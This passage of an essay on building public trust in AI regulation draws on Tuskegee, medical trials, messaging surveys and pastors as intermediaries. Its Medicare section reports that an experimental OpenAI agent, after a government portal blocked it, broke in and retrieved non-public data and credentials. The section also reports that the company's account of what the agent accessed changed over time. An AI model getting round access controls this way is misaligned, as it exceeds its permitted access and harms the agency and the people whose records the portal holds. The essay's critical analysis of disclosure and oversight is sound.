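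The trial's small number of doctors is a weakness. City Journal's opinion piece *Disastrous push to resegregate health care* counts six Black doctors and eight others, and points out that the six may have been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to race. The men who saw non-Black doctors were the control group for the main comparison, so the piece is wrong to complain that the trial had no meaningful one. But the trial would have needed many non-Black patients to show whether the six doctors were more persuasive with everyone. Only twelve took part, by accident, and they were less likely to accept invasive services from a Black doctor, but twelve is too few to settle the question. The main result did hold when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. Their estimate that Black doctors could cut the gap in heart deaths between Black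 and white men by 19 percent is much less certain, because it extrapolates from a single visit.

Two larger trials during the Covid-19 pandemic used videos instead of meetings. In May 2020, Alsan, the physician Fatima Cody Stanford and colleagues showed Black and Latino adults short films in which doctors of different races explained how to avoid infection. They analysed nearly 11,700 responses and found that the films improved viewers' knowledge. Black viewers asked for about 8 percent more links to further information when the doctors were Black, but there was no such increase among Latino viewers when the doctors were Latino. Acknowledging racial inequality in some of the films made no significant difference.

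That summer, Carlos Torres and colleagues ran a similar trial with 18,223 Black and white adults. The films again improved knowledge, but the effect did not differ significantly by the doctor's race or by whether the message acknowledged racial injustice. Neither trial directly observed how people behaved afterwards.

The trials differ too much for a strict comparison, but showing people a face of their own race seems to achieve little by itself. The Oakland doctors could answer a man's questions, which a photograph or film cannot do. An AI company that hired Black spokespeople for its advertisements would be doing something similar to showing the photographs in the Oakland trial, which had no effect.

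Even a good conversation about AI would lack much of what helped the Oakland doctors. A flu vaccine directly benefits the man who accepts it, and he can ask neighbours who had one last year whether it harmed them. To accept an AI warning, he must believe in a distant risk that he cannot check, and perhaps support a rule that will burden him. The doctors also had good evidence that their services were useful, so a man who agreed to them was probably better off. Most proposed AI rules lack such evidence, and a more persuasive messenger could win support for a bad rule as easily as for a good one.

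### Talking about jobs instead of extinction

Campaigners can also change their message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have attracted attention without starting a mass movement. They say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and care more about what affects them personally. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and expect the resulting public pressure to produce laws that also reduce the most serious risks.

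In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

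This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. It also records only what people say would persuade them, without testing whether they would take an action such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The best-scoring theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

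Some of the results also fit the argument poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, so people may respond to a catastrophe they can picture. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test also predates the 2026 incidents, which gave the public real examples of AI agents escaping control.

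The test is a poor guide for communities with a history of abuse. The researchers weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and vote, but not by race. Inequality was one of the weaker themes overall, yet the Chicago Crusader built its case for AI rules on discrimination. An editor who followed the national ranking might drop the subject that matters most to her readers.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in finding that a campaign could succeed. But they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

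The main objection to a campaigner who fears extinction but speaks only of jobs is that she hides her reason for wanting a rule. The job losses may be real and the rule may be good, but her listeners don't know what they are helping her achieve. She might later give up the protection for workers in exchange for limits on training large models, which her listeners never asked for. The Havasupai may recognise this approach, because scientists used their blood for studies they had not agreed to, though signing a petition is far less serious than giving blood.

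The advice about stories is harder to defend. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that a vivid case, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend using this tendency and consider such stories relevant "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that relies on the audience's mistake would work just as well if the danger were tiny, so it counts as manipulation under the test. Campaigners could tell the same story and say how common such deaths are, if that is known.

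They could also talk about jobs and then say that they fear extinction too. This would probably lose them little support, because Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people care less about AI's immediate harms. A listener who thought extinction far-fetched could still support the protection for workers, and she would know what her allies believed.

### Pastors as intermediaries

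A community may prefer to hear about AI from someone it already knows. Adolphus Lacey, the Brooklyn pastor who uses ChatGPT to check his sermons, wants Black churches to take on this role. In a column that BlackPressUSA distributed in October 2026, he recalls that churches registered voters, ran food pantries and sat with families in hospital. He wants faith leaders to be present where AI developers make decisions. In its report on faith, in which Lacey appears, OpenAI promises that AI should never become an arbiter of religious truth. Lacey intends to hold the company to its word, and thinks he can do that best "from inside".

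There is a good case for this approach. AIDS activists changed drug trials only after they met with the researchers, and a pastor who talks to engineers may hear about a problem while they can still fix it. A company that wants churchgoers as customers would also be embarrassed if a pastor it had featured withdrew his support. Staying away would not keep AI out of churches. In a September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,003 Protestant pastors, cited by Lacey, 42 percent were using AI in their ministry or experimenting with it.

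The danger is that OpenAI borrows the pastor's credibility. His congregation has reason to trust him because of what he has done for them, but that isn't evidence about OpenAI's models. Unlike the AIDS activists, who had votes on committees, a pastor who appears in a company's report without any power over its decisions is near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where officials use residents' names to promote a plan.

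The promise Lacey wants to enforce also concerns only what a chatbot says about religion. OpenAI could keep it and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon. Churchgoers might take his approval of how the chatbot discusses religion as approval of the model's safety, although he has not claimed to have checked the company's safety tests.

If the company later harms the congregation, members may also lose faith in their pastor, and so lose a source whose motives differ from the company's. He could reduce this risk by publishing any payment or agreement, keeping the right to criticise, and saying what he could not examine. The National Black Church Initiative has stayed outside and asked Congress for a slowdown, which gives it less access but leaves it free to object. A community can use both approaches, as the AIDS movement did.

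### Disclosure and redress in Tuskegee and Canberra

Officials had several chances to end the Tuskegee study themselves. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained internally in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue, so he eventually gave the story to the press.

In 1973 the civil rights lawyer Fred Gray sued on behalf of the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. The government settled the next year for about $10 million. Surviving men with syphilis received $37,500 each, the heirs of those who had died received $15,000, and the men in the comparison group received less. The government also agreed to provide lifetime medical care, which it later extended to infected wives and children. No official was prosecuted. President Clinton apologised at the White House in May 1997, 25 years after the study became public, when only eight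 of the men were still alive.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website did far less harm, but it shows how a leading AI company and a government handled disclosure. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information, the agent broke in. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

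| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
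| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. During that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned to give notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, but his account does not explain why the company chose a public inbox.

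The government then took another 14 days to tell the public. It had grounds for a short delay, because publicity could have attracted other hackers before the portal went offline. But three days after the portal went offline, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Albanese complained that the company had been late, but the government's 14 days made up a third of the time between OpenAI's discovery and the public announcement.

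OpenAI's account of what the agent had reached also changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company said on 29 September that the agent had accessed credentials. Both times, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The correction may reflect further investigation, but it gives a wary listener a reason to ask who else has checked the claim about patients.

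Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, which counts in the company's favour. Reporting a failure that nobody else would have found is better evidence of honesty than confessing after a newspaper has the story. The officials in charge of the Tuskegee study never volunteered such a report.

Services Australia also runs Centrelink, which sent out the false Robodebt bills. People who received those bills had to rely on the same agency, and on OpenAI, for assurance that their records were safe. Officials described the breach as low impact, and they may be right, but the false bills had given these people reason to doubt what officials told them.

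### What followed the Medicare breach

OpenAI promised technical help for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts. The parliamentary committee wanted outside experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The recommendations include considering a duty to report incidents within a fixed time, but they don't create that duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government published the recommendations without the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*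 (2026).

OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. Head Topics reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law, and companies that report promptly would receive some protection from penalties. That protection would give companies a reason to come forward, but it could look like an amnesty unless the regulator publishes the reports and the protection ends when a company leaves something out of its report.

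The Tuskegee survivors could sue on their own once the story was public. An Australian whose records had been exposed would first have to learn of the exposure from the company or the agency, and both might prefer to keep it quiet. A duty to notify the people affected, as well as the government, would let them seek redress without waiting for the company or the agency to act.

### Whether an apology changes trust

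No well-known study measured trust among the same people before and after the Tuskegee settlement or Clinton's apology. The 1998 survey that Alsan and Wanamaker used shows that some distrust remained a year after the apology, but without an earlier survey nobody can say whether the apology reduced it.

In a 2008 survey by Ralph Katz and colleagues, Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say they would take part in medical research despite having heard of the apology. But the same was true of people who had heard of the study that prompted the apology, so the result is not evidence that the apology made the difference. The Covid-19 trials found no clear benefit from acknowledging racial injustice, but they tested a doctor's brief statement in a film, which is much less than an apology from a president.

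The best experiment on apologies concerns a trivial harm, late Uber trips. Basil Halperin and colleagues studied about 1.5 million Uber customers and sent some of those who had had a late trip an apology, a $5 coupon or both. Coupons increased later spending, but apologies alone had little effect, and repeated apologies could reduce it. However, customers may use a taxi service without trusting it. A coupon that makes up for a late taxi would also insult someone whose father died of untreated syphilis.

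An apology is also weak evidence of change because a company can easily apologise without reforming. Suppose a listener thinks a company has a 30 percent chance of reforming, and that 90 percent of companies that mean to reform would apologise, compared with 80 percent of those that do not. An apology should raise her estimate only to about 33 percent. If 60 percent of reforming companies would give outside inspectors permanent access, but only 10 percent of the others would, that step should raise her estimate from 30 to 72 percent. The apology may still matter to her because it acknowledges that the company wronged people and that they were right to complain.

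No published survey appears to show how the Medicare breach or OpenAI's apology affected Australians' trust. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese called the company constructive and open after it apologised, but he was speaking as a politician who had to work with it. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Researchers could learn whether enforcement restores any of the trust that Robodebt destroyed by surveying people who received Robodebt bills, and similar people who did not, before the new regulator opens and again after its first investigation.
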